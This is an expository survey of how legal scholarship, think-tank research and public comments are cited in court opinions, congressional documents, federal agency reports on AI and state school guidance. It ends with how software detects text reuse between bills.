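Robert Hume, a political scientist, argued in 2010 that federal judges cite articles partly to persuade. In Burnworth's summary of that work, judges cite sources without legal authority when they expect others to resist or narrow a ruling, because the citations make it look well supported. Resistance is most likely in important and divisive cases, which could explain why Schwartz and Petherbridge found the most citations there. If Hume is right, much of this is symbolic use. Burnworth doesn't try to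 settle whether the recent increase in citations comes from justices citing their ideological allies or trying to defend unpopular decisions.

Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, described something between the two. Judges are supposed to state the law, not their own opinions, and the first judge to face a new question has no precedent to cite. Citing an article at least shows that someone else who works on the law agrees. The citation doesn't show whether the article also gave the judge the idea.

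Telling these uses apart requires reading the citations one by one. Harrison and Mashburn (2015) did this in *Citations, Justifications, and the Troubled State of Legal Scholarship* for articles published in 2003 by journals at the hundred top-ranked American law schools. Over about ten years, 198 articles from the schools' main law reviews received 126 citations from courts and 6,438 from other publications, mostly by academics. Harrison and Mashburn then selected 100 court citations, to both these articles and articles in specialised journals, and examined how each was used in the opinion.

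In 18 of the 100 citations, the author's reasoning seemed to influence the court. One of these was in an antitrust ruling that relied on an economic argument about why a seller might charge customers different prices. In 54, the court used the article only for description. For example, an appeals court cited Orin Kerr's 2003 article on internet surveillance to describe what a federal statute already provided. The other 28 neither influenced the reasoning nor supplied information, and often appeared in a string of references. In a check on 50 citations of articles from 2001, only 5 were substantive.

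Harrison and Mashburn made these judgements themselves and say they tried to be generous. They conclude that raw citation counts are a deeply flawed measure of impact. Applying their proportion to the appeals courts' 7.6 per cent would suggest that an article visibly affected the reasoning in roughly one reported opinion in seventy. This figure is very rough because the two studies cover different courts and years and some opinions cite several articles. It also leaves out uncited influence, such as an argument a lawyer took from an article and used in a brief without credit.

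They also found that academics cited articles in highly ranked journals far more often than other articles, but that a journal's rank had no statistically reliable effect on citation by courts in general. The preference for Harvard and Yale may be largely limited to the Supreme Court.

### How articles reach judges

Judges have little time to browse journals, so most articles probably reach them through someone else, such as a law clerk. Brett Kavanaugh said in 2023 that he always requires his clerks to include law review articles in the background binders they prepare for each case. Sirico suggested that clerks from elite law schools may favour the journals they once helped to edit.

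Lawyers also bring articles to judges' attention by citing them in briefs, perhaps choosing prestigious journals in the expectation that these carry more weight. Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, however, in a guide to persuading judges quoted by the law firm Porter Wright (2017), tell advocates not to expect "the Court, or even the law clerks, to read your secondary authority". Judges may also find an article cited in a lower court's opinion or a friend-of-the-court brief.

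Some of these routes are easier to trace than others. Briefs are dated and usually public, so a researcher can check whether an article appeared in one before the judge cited it. If it did, a lawyer probably chose it because it helped a client. If it appears in no brief or earlier opinion, someone in the judge's chambers probably found it. The binders, however, are private. Researchers also can't tell from either finding whether the judge read the article before or after reaching a conclusion.

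Professors can also write to a court directly through friend-of-the-court briefs, which they often sign as a group. A brief lets them address the exact question in the case without the long wait for journal publication. A search for journal abbreviations won't find these briefs. A brief normally supports one side or a particular result, so professors' signatures don't make it neutral research, and the other side can often find professors of its own.

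### Scholarship in rulings on AI

Cases about AI often raise questions that no court has answered, and opinions in such cases cite scholarship more often than most. In most of the five-year periods that Pierce and Reuben examined, between 9 and 14 per cent of appeals opinions containing the phrase "first impression" cited a journal, compared with roughly 3 to 6 per cent of all appeals opinions. But many of the first AI rulings have come from federal trial courts, which cite journals less often. The share of trial court opinions citing one did not exceed 4.7 per cent in any of those periods.

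A law review article can shape a ruling on AI through an older precedent, as it did in two copyright cases. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, ruled on whether companies may copy books to train language models. Both applied fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and found that training was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York, had proposed the transformative-use test in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1990. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, citing his article repeatedly.

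This is a clear case of instrumental use, although Leval was a judge, not a professor. Since 1994 other judges have been able to apply his idea by citing *Campbell* alone. Citation counts don't measure this kind of influence, especially when an article's idea is so widely accepted that nobody needs to cite the article.

A group of copyright professors also filed a friend-of-the-court brief in *Kadrey*, supporting the authors suing Meta. They argued that training a model on books wasn't transformative, because it resembled using books to educate human writers. Chhabria disagreed on that point and ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. He also wrote that training would often be unlawful where a model could flood the market with competing works. Crediting this reasoning to a particular article would require ruling out other sources, including a Copyright Office report that had set out a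 similar theory the month before.

Courts have less need for scholarship when a statute gives a fairly direct answer. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a machine can't be the author of a work under the Copyright Act. The court relied on provisions that make sense only for human authors, such as the one that measures the length of a copyright by the author's life. That argument doesn't depend on scholarship, though an article could support it.

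In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed a trampoline at ground level. The appeals court in Atlanta did not need to settle what the word meant to decide the case, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate concurrence suggesting that courts consider using language models, alongside dictionaries, to find the ordinary meaning of words. He cited an article that two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, had circulated the year before, which proposed using such models to interpret contracts.

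The dates and the citation suggest that the article influenced Newsom, but he says the idea came to him when, frustrated after long work with dictionaries, he wondered aloud to a clerk how ChatGPT would answer the question. If that account is right, the article helped him develop and defend a suggestion he had reached another way. He was writing only for himself, so other courts are free to ignore his suggestion.

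## Citations of research and think tanks in legislative documents

Congress has no duty to give reasons for passing a statute, as Spence notes in *What Congress Knows and Sometimes Doesn't Know*, so researchers who want to count citations in lawmaking look in related documents. Congressional committees publish hearing transcripts with the witnesses' prepared statements, and they usually issue a report when they send a bill to the full chamber. Agencies and think tanks also publish reports. Many of these documents cite sources, and researchers can now use commercial databases to count millions of those citations.

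### How the databases find citations

Most recent studies use Overton, a database that collects documents written mainly for or by policymakers. *A Taxonomy of Sources of Policy Citations* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026) puts its size at more than 21 million documents from 193 countries.

According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, software splits each document into chunks, typically paragraphs, and scores each chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names or "et al." If the score is high enough, the software picks out the title, year and source and searches for them in Crossref, a non-profit registry where most academic publishers record their articles. A close enough result counts as a match. Each article in Crossref has a permanent identifier, called a DOI, that researchers can use to look up its field, date and academic citations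 in other databases.

The company would rather miss a reference than match it wrongly. It aims for at least 98 per cent of matches to be correct and for the software to find at least 80 per cent of scholarly references. It reports finding 95 per cent or more in most English-language sources that cite journal articles. However, the software can't match an article that isn't in Crossref, which matters a great deal for law.

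Policy documents cite only a small share of published research. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) checked 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that 3.9 per cent had been cited in policy documents indexed by Overton by June 2020. The share was 12.3 per cent in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.9 per cent in mathematics and computer science. Citations accumulate slowly, so any current count will understate the use of recent work on AI. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.5 per cent of the papers from 2010 but only 0.8 per cent of those from 2019. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found scholarly references in only 7.7 per cent of Overton's documents.

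Counts of direct citations also miss research that arrives second-hand, as when a committee cites a think-tank report that relies on a journal article. *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect routes between research articles and AI policy documents. But indirect links can't show which papers mattered, because nearly every paper has one. According to *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025), documents from intergovernmental organisations directly cite only 0.71 per cent of papers published since 2015, yet 93.3 per cent connect to those documents through chains of citations.

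### Think tanks as suppliers of research

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, analysed about 2 million American policy documents produced from 1998 to September 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations. They called a document "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific publication. When government organisations cited policy documents without any science, they mostly cited one another, but the science-based documents they cited came most often from think tanks, ahead of other government bodies and intergovernmental organisations. The same was true at federal, state and city level, and think tanks produced close to 58 per cent of the science-based documents that Congress cited.

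This makes think tanks the largest outside source of such documents, but the comparison covers only policy documents and leaves out journal articles that committees cite directly. Even a long report counts as science-based if it cites a single paper. The think tanks also include the National Bureau of Economic Research, which mostly circulates working papers by university economists, so some of the apparent reliance on think tanks is reliance on academic research.

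Committees also tend to cite think tanks that share the majority party's outlook. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50 per cent higher than under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20 per cent lower. In the Senate, Democratic control raised the odds for left-leaning think tanks by nearly 40 per cent but made no statistically reliable difference for right-leaning ones. Kim and colleagues adjusted for policy area and for trends over time, but the House changed hands only three times in those years, so the effect of a new majority is hard to separate from whatever else happened during its term. The pattern is consistent with the idea that think tanks mostly provide a legislative subsidy, helping lawmakers who already agree with them.

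Think tanks divide along similar lines when they cite each other. Left-leaning institutions cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning institutions cited their own side a little more than twice as often as the other. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which has 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones. A left-leaning institution choosing among them at random would cite its own side about one and a half times as often as the other, so this imbalance explains only a small part of the tenfold gap, unless left-leaning institutions also publish far more. The share of citations that stay on one side has grown over two decades, almost entirely on the left. Right-leaning think tanks have, if anything, begun to cite the other side slightly more, though still rarely.

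Documents that cite research are less insular, especially when the research is highly cited. Both left and right cite more from institutions that Kim and colleagues class as non-ideological, such as the RAND Corporation, so the lower insularity doesn't mean that the two sides read each other's reports. It is unclear from the study whether research reduces partisanship or less partisan subjects attract more research.

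### Whether the parties cite the same research

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compares 49,345 congressional committee documents with 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite research as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its citations of research rose by an average of 196 in the next two-year Congress. This last result is the most convincing of the three because it compares the same committee under each party's control.

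The party gap in congressional citations was widest in the House and in committee meeting documents. These documents are largely hearing transcripts and witness statements, so many of the citations come from witnesses. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so the gap partly reflects whom each party invites to testify. Committee members may never have read the studies cited in their committee's documents.

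Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers had citations from both parties. A paper with one citation can't have one from each party, and a paper with two would get both from the same party half the time if the parties cited equally often and at random. To estimate how many papers would have citations from both parties by chance, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the party labels while keeping the number of citations per paper and per party the same. The expected share was 12 to 13 per cent.

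The difference between the parties remained when Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles, so subject matter alone does not explain it. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute cited studies of who gains and loses income, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited almost only studies of job losses. They cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. Some of the gap may also reflect the research available to cite, since American scientists are mostly Democrats and, as the researchers acknowledge, may choose questions more useful to the left.

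Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both sides cited 6.7 per cent of the papers, against an expected 14.1 per cent. The two studies use the same references, so the slightly higher figure reflects a different way of counting, not growing agreement. The papers that both sides cite tend to be older and more prominent. Nearly 70 per cent were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with about 55 per cent of papers that only one side cited, according to Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*.

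Overlap was highest in subjects such as public finance and health-care costs. In computer science it was only 20 to 25 per cent of the expected level, among the lowest of any field. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that technical research on AI will give the parties common ground, but few of the documents were about AI. Furnas and Wang also point out that parties citing the same paper may read it differently or use it for their own purposes.

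### Preprints in work on AI policy

AI researchers usually post their papers online as preprints before peer review, often on a site called arXiv. There is good evidence that academics who write about AI policy increasingly cite these papers, but much less evidence about lawmakers. The first version of *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), which a later paper has replaced, measured the share of American journal articles containing the words "AI" and "policy" that cited at least one arXiv preprint. That share rose from 2.8 per cent in 2015 to 37.8 per cent in 2024. The average for the whole decade, 2,363 of 6,252 articles, is also 37.8 per cent, so the share must have been higher in some earlier year, and the timing of the rise is doubtful.

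These are academic articles about policy, and committee staff may not cite the same kinds of sources. In the congressional data to early 2021, preprints made up 1.4 per cent of the papers that only Democratic-controlled committees cited and 1.8 per cent of those that only Republican-controlled ones cited. Those figures cover every subject and probably miss many AI preprints, because arXiv began issuing DOIs only in 2022 and registers them with an organisation other than Crossref. Preprints also reach government through public comments to federal agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that research citations in such comments on AI are split almost evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles.

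### From committee documents to statutes

None of the congressional studies covers the period in which legislatures wrote most of their AI laws. The committee data in the two partisan comparisons end with the 116th Congress in January 2021, and Kim and colleagues' data end eight months later, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The partisan patterns in these data may have carried over to AI legislation, but nobody has shown that they did.

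A citation in a committee document doesn't show that the research influenced a law, and some hearings aren't about a bill at all. Committee staff usually write the report on a bill after the members have voted to approve it, so a study cited in the report may have shaped the bill or may only help to defend it. A citation at a hearing held before the committee settled on the bill's text is somewhat better evidence of influence, particularly if the text then changed in the direction the study recommended. Furnas and colleagues say their counts can't separate substantive uses of research from strategic ones, or detect conceptual use.

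Witness lists also show whom Congress hears from, including people who cite nothing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, assembles a list of 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Such a list can show whether law professors testify more or less often than before, but not whether anyone took their advice.

### Why law reviews are missing

Counts based on DOIs work badly for legal scholarship because most American law reviews have never used them. Pacher (2022), in *Legal Information Management*, checked the journals in a leading index of social science. In late 2021, 97.9 per cent of the communication studies journals recorded their articles in Crossref, compared with 61.1 per cent of the law journals. Of the 51 student-edited law reviews in the index, only two did so, those of the universities of Pittsburgh and Michigan.

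The situation has improved slowly since then. HeinOnline's *Building the Future of Legal Scholarship* (2026) reports that many law reviews still lack DOIs, although HeinOnline has an interest in saying so because it offers to register them. It gives the example of the *Utah Law Review*, where every link to an article created before 2017 is now broken. Valeri Craigle, the librarian who arranged for the journal to adopt DOIs, explains that student editors want to finish each issue and leave its distribution and preservation to someone else. Registration also costs money and adds to the editors' work. The problem also exists in Germany. *Measuring Bibliometric Coverage of German Law Journals* (Boulanger, Fejzo and Rimmert, 2025) argues that poor coverage in the standard databases is a main reason why few people have done citation studies of German legal scholarship.

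If a committee report cites a *Harvard Law Review* article that isn't in Crossref, Overton's software will normally not record the citation. Many law professors also post drafts on SSRN, a repository that registers DOIs, and the software may match the reference to the draft. The loss is hard to measure from the published figures. Kim and colleagues linked 94.3 per cent of the DOIs in their documents to a record of the publication, but that figure excludes articles without a DOI. Their category for law and legal studies must lean heavily towards journals from commercial and university presses, and away from the student-edited reviews in which American law professors publish most of their proposals.

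A researcher could avoid the problem by searching committee reports and hearings for the names of law reviews, as Schwartz and Petherbridge did with appeals court opinions. No one seems to have done this for Congress or any state legislature. One reason may be that law professors have mostly studied courts. Garrett complained in *Legal Scholarship in the Age of Legislation* that they gave very little attention to Congress and the state legislatures, although most new law is statutory. Such a search would be feasible for Congress but much harder for the states, where most AI laws originate, because many state legislatures publish little explanation of their bills.

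### White's case that legislatures ignore empirical work

This section has no count of such citations, and the best-known writing on the question is an essay about commercial law, *Phoebe's Lament* (White, 2000). White, a law professor at Michigan, thinks that law professors do little large-scale empirical work and that legislatures use little of what they get. He imagines a social scientist called Phoebe who knows nothing about law schools. She would expect professors to spend much of their time collecting data on how laws affect business, and legislatures to make heavy use of the results, and White thinks she would be almost completely wrong on both points. He writes that the legislative process has "a powerful immunity to empirical work" and believes that strong reasons will keep it that way. He includes the private bodies that draft model commercial laws for the states, even though their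 members are mostly lawyers and might be expected to read more research than politicians do.

White's evidence is mainly the lack of good examples. The best one he can find is a 1907 study of small loans in New York by the Russell Sage Foundation, which apparently led directly to laws on such lending. White is an experienced observer, but his judgement concerns one field and one kind of research. A professor who proposes a new agency or legal duty, as Elizabeth Warren did for consumer credit, is doing a different kind of work from the research he had in mind.

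Furnas and colleagues estimate that the share of congressional and think-tank documents citing research rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to more than 35 per cent in 2020. But the increase was steepest among think tanks, and more citations don't show that legislators acted on the research. White's own example involved a study, but by 1916 the Russell Sage Foundation had also helped to draft a model small-loan law, and its staff spent years persuading states to adopt it.

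## Evidence in public comments and agency guidance

Legislators can ignore any article or report, but federal agencies have less freedom to do so when they make rules through notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires. Anyone may comment, so a law professor can submit an argument to the officials writing the rule.

### Why agencies have to answer

The Act requires an agency only to consider comments and to publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. It doesn't mention a duty to answer comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains how courts created that duty. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that an agency acts irrationally if it completely fails to answer vital questions raised in important comments. For decades judges treated such silence as a sign that a rule was arbitrary, which is a ground for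 striking it down. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015) the Supreme Court went further and made the reply part of the required procedure, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The Court didn't explain this statement or need it to decide the case, but lower courts have followed it without hesitation.

Legal analysis can influence rules through public comments. An agency can ignore a comment that only expresses dislike of a proposal. But if a commenter argues that the agency lacks the power to make the rule, or sets out a workable alternative, staff need to write a reply, even if they disagree, because anyone who later sues can point to a missing reply.

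The duty to respond to comments covers only rules made through notice and comment. Agencies also publish requests for information, which ask for views before the agency has proposed anything, and guidance, which advises people without binding them. Much federal work on AI has taken these forms, in which an agency usually does not have to respond to a professor's submission.

### What commenters supply

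Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters send to agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for terms such as "large language model" and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. A docket is an agency's file on one proposal or request. Each docket they kept had to be strongly related to AI and had to have led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

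The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, mostly from individuals. They then removed mass-campaign duplicates, extra attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664. One of their regression tables lists only 26 dockets, so some of the 40 seem to have dropped out.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers tested it on 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81 and 90 per cent of the hand-marked ones. Software then sorted the citations by format or web address. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to identify 2,714 that remained, and the researchers accepted its answer only when it reported high confidence. They checked 623 of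 these answers and found 620 correct.

Of the 26,540 citations, 54 per cent were to websites, 20 per cent to research articles, 19 per cent to government documents and 6 per cent to legal sources such as statutes and cases. Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared groups of commenters at equal comment length. The table gives their estimates as multiples of the citation rate for businesses, the largest group.

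| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*Not reliably different from business.

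Universities cite about eight times as much research as businesses do, although the plausible range is wide, from about 4.6 to 14.6 times. They don't cite noticeably more law than businesses, but trade associations do. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. On these figures, an agency reading AI comments will find more statutes and cases in a trade association's submission than in a university's, but nobody measured the quality of the legal reasoning.

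Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8 per cent cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55 per cent. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. No type of commenter was reliably more likely than another to cite its own work. In Tran and colleagues' figures, 40 per cent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses, which contradicts the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, a higher share than for any other group.

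Preprints made up 41.9 per cent of research citations, and this share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 separate preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. An agency that waited for peer review would have missed much of the research that commenters on every side relied on.

Tran and colleagues present these results as evidence against information capture, at least through comments alone. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, used that term in 2010 for the advantage that well-resourced groups gain by submitting more technical material than anyone else can read or answer. The study is a weak test of her idea because it compares comments at equal length and leaves out extra attachments, which mostly excludes the volume that worried her. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research that found organised interests filing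 huge comments, apparently to pack the record for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information.

The study also describes civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen an agency's choices, because these groups cite every kind of source heavily. But an advocacy group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment favoured, so they can't tell a broad survey of options from a well-documented case for one.

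### What agencies do with comments

All these figures describe what commenters supplied, not what officials read or used. Many of the dockets have not produced a regulation, so there is no regulatory text to check against the comments. Most evidence on how agencies respond to comments comes from subjects other than AI.

Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence over rules. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. More recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best a weak association between what commenters ask for and what the final rule contains.

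Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because a careful rejection protects a rule in court while leaving the policy as they wanted it. A professor whose comment appears in the published explanation of a rule may therefore have changed nothing. Even where the text did change, the agency may have had other reasons, so the remaining third isn't a count of successful comments.

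In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro examined comments on rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when the comment concerned substance. Comments on a rule's legal foundation received much more detailed replies than others but rarely led to policy changes.

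This is discouraging for legal scholars, but understandable. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, its lawyers have usually decided that it has the power to act, and conceding that it doesn't would mean abandoning the rule. The lawyers write a long reply because a judge may read it. The comment can still matter if someone sues and the court finds the reply inadequate, but its influence on the law then comes through litigation.

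Comments also come late in the rulemaking process. Holm and Goodwin cite research showing that organised groups influence rules both before and during the formal comment period. Early conversations with an agency leave fewer records than comments do, so studies of comments probably underestimate the influence of people who can get a meeting.

### The Copyright Office on AI training

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a fully footnoted report, considers whether developers need permission to train generative AI on copyrighted works. The Office advises Congress on copyright, and it began this study with a notice of inquiry in August 2023 that drew more than 10,000 comments. Because it was writing a report rather than a rule, the Office had no duty to answer the comments, but it cited a great many of them, mostly to record what each side believed.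 It relied more on cases and articles to support its own statements.

Commenters disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. Google told the Office that models don't contain copies, and OpenAI described a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as reflecting statistical relationships. Publishers pointed to models that reproduce text almost word for word. To reconcile these positions, the Office turned to an article by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. They explain that the patterns a model learns can be highly abstract, highly specific or anything in between, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorised work.

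The Office then applied this to the law, reasoning that if a model can produce a near-copy of a work that the user didn't supply, the work must exist in some form in the weights. In that case, it said, there is "a strong argument" that copying the weights copies the work. That would affect anyone who downloads or shares such a model, even if they had no part in training it. Cooper and Grimmelmann's article clearly shaped the explanation, but the conclusion could also have come from *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), in which a federal trial court allowed a similar claim to proceed. The Office endorsed that court's reasoning too.

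Cooper and Grimmelmann posted the article in April 2024, several months after the comment period had ended, so it didn't come in with the original comments either. Officials may have found it themselves, or someone may have mentioned it at one of the Office's later meetings with interested groups. A study of the sources cited in comments would have missed it.

In its comment, Meta argued that memorisation is rare, citing a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which one language model had memorised about one per cent of its training data. But the Office consulted the study, noted that the dataset held more than 200 million documents, and observed that even one per cent may not be trivial.

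The Office quoted a comment by three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, which described how developers scrape the web and store copies of millions or billions of works. It used the quotation to support its view that building a training dataset involves copying that would infringe without permission or a defence. Most commenters agreed with that view or didn't dispute it. The professors' main argument was that training is fair use because it extracts abstractions that copyright doesn't protect and makes something new from them. The Office reported this as one side's opinion. It accepted that training on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but rejected the claim that training is inherently transformative because it doesn't use a work's expression. The comment would count as a success in a tally of citations, although the Office accepted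 only part of its main argument.

Katherine Lee and colleagues argued in a comment that a model adapted for a new purpose may need a different fair use analysis from the model it was built on. The Office agreed that courts should consider each use separately. But several trade groups had made much the same point, and the Office relied mainly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023, before the inquiry began. The Office would very likely have reached this conclusion without the comment from Lee and colleagues.

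The Office cited older scholarship as background. It cited Pierre Leval's article alongside *Campbell* for the meaning of transformative use, and Barton Beebe's statistical study of fair use rulings from 1978 to 2005 for the statement that courts usually find transformative uses fair. Beebe found that all 13 appeals court opinions and 27 of the 29 trial court opinions that called a use transformative also called it fair. The Office cited Benjamin Sobel's 2017 article only for a side point, that short-lived copies made during training may matter little when developers make so many lasting ones.

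The Office's most discussed conclusion concerns harm to markets. According to the National Law Review, the Office read the statute as covering any effect on a work's potential market, including dilution by the speed and scale at which AI produces works of the same kind. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had warned in its comment about AI "flooding the market" with substitutes, but the resemblance is too general to show that the Office took the theory from that comment. According to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Office saw possible merit in some government intervention in licensing but preferred to let the market develop its own arrangements for now.

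The Office released the report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and said it expected no substantive changes. The next day, the Trump administration dismissed the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. In July, HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025) noted that no final version had appeared and that it was unclear how far the report would become the Office's policy. The report doesn't bind courts, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

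### A template for schools

State education departments have used outside work far more directly. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,539 pages of official advice on AI in schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Schools don't have to follow this guidance, although organisations often treat such advice as binding in practice. Oregon published the earliest in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

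The 36 documents cite 328 sources, but two-thirds of these appear in only one state's guidance. The more widely cited sources are mostly federal laws and a few connected non-profits. Twenty-eight jurisdictions, or 78 per cent, cite TeachAI, which publishes a toolkit with model guidance for schools. The same number cite the US Department of Education, and 29 cite the main federal law on student privacy. Sixteen cite Code.org, which helped to launch TeachAI, and 16 cite Digital Promise, which wrote the toolkit with Code.org and TeachAI. Universities, research institutes and think tanks supply 78 of the sources, but on average fewer than two states cite each one.

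Some states reused TeachAI's text as well as citing it. Wyoming's guidance uses the toolkit's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues also compared the wording of the documents by computer and counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 almost identical sentences. Wyoming's use of the template is better evidence of TeachAI's influence than either total, because the totals overstate that influence. They include wording that states share with one another, and one copied paragraph produces dozens of overlapping phrases.

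This is a clear case of instrumental use, and the circumstances explain much of it. Schools wanted advice quickly, few education departments had AI specialists, and TeachAI offered finished text. A department can issue guidance without a legislative vote, and usually with less formal procedure than a binding rule requires, so fewer people have a chance to rewrite a borrowed paragraph.

States borrowed less from each other. Twenty-one of the 36 cite another state's work, making 61 citations between them. In only 8 of these did a state take something specific, as when Wisconsin presented material as "borrowed from" Washington. The rest are footnotes and reading-list entries. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which all published early, are among the most cited. The study's first author discloses that he helped write Washington's guidance.

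Memon and colleagues tested whether a state's population, resources or politics predicted which topics its guidance covered. The only clear link was that states with more Native American students were more likely to discuss tribal communities. The tests could easily miss moderate differences, since there were only 36 documents and most cover the same main topics. Still, one would expect this result if many departments were working from the same few sources.

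Of the 22 guidance documents that name contributors, 21 cite a non-profit, but only 7 list one as a contributor. Most of the people named work for schools or the state education department, so a researcher who looked only at committee membership would conclude that educators and officials wrote the guidance by themselves. The borrowed text may not reach many teachers. In a 2026 Gallup survey that Memon and colleagues cite, only 18 per cent of teachers said their school's administrators had given them any formal guidance on AI.

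## Comparing the wording of bills

A side-by-side reading of Wyoming's AI guidance for schools and TeachAI's template shows that the text is the same. There are far too many bills to compare by hand, however. State legislatures consider roughly 70,000 a year, according to the page for the *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a 2015 project by Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellows. Checking just 1,804 AI bills against one another would take about 1.6 million comparisons. Researchers therefore use software to find text reuse, the same wording in two documents, which they take as a sign of copying.

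### How software scores a match

The simplest method splits each text into overlapping word sequences and counts the ones they share. Suppose a think tank publishes a model bill with this definition:

> Automated decision system means any software that partly determines whether a person gets a job, a home or a loan.

The sentence has 20 words, so it contains 18 three-word sequences, from "automated decision system" to "or a loan". A senator introduces a bill with the same sentence, except that "solely" replaces "partly". Three sequences include the changed word and the other 15 are identical, so the senator's definition shares 15 of 18 sequences with the original, or 83 per cent. (Some researchers divide by the number of different sequences in the two texts together, here 21, which gives 71 per cent.)

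The legal effect changes much more. The think tank's version covers a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to choose from. The senator's version doesn't, because the manager also helps make the decision, so employers could avoid the law by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. Yet if the senator copied a 2,000-word model bill and changed only that word, 1,995 of its 1,998 sequences would still match. Real bills differ in similar ways. A 2023 California bill covered tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, whereas Colorado's AI Act requires only a "substantial factor".

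Rewording can hide the similarity between two definitions. Another senator might write, "A computer program counts as an automated decision system if it helps to decide applications for work, housing or credit." This covers nearly the same software as the think tank's definition, but the only three-word sequence they share is "automated decision system".

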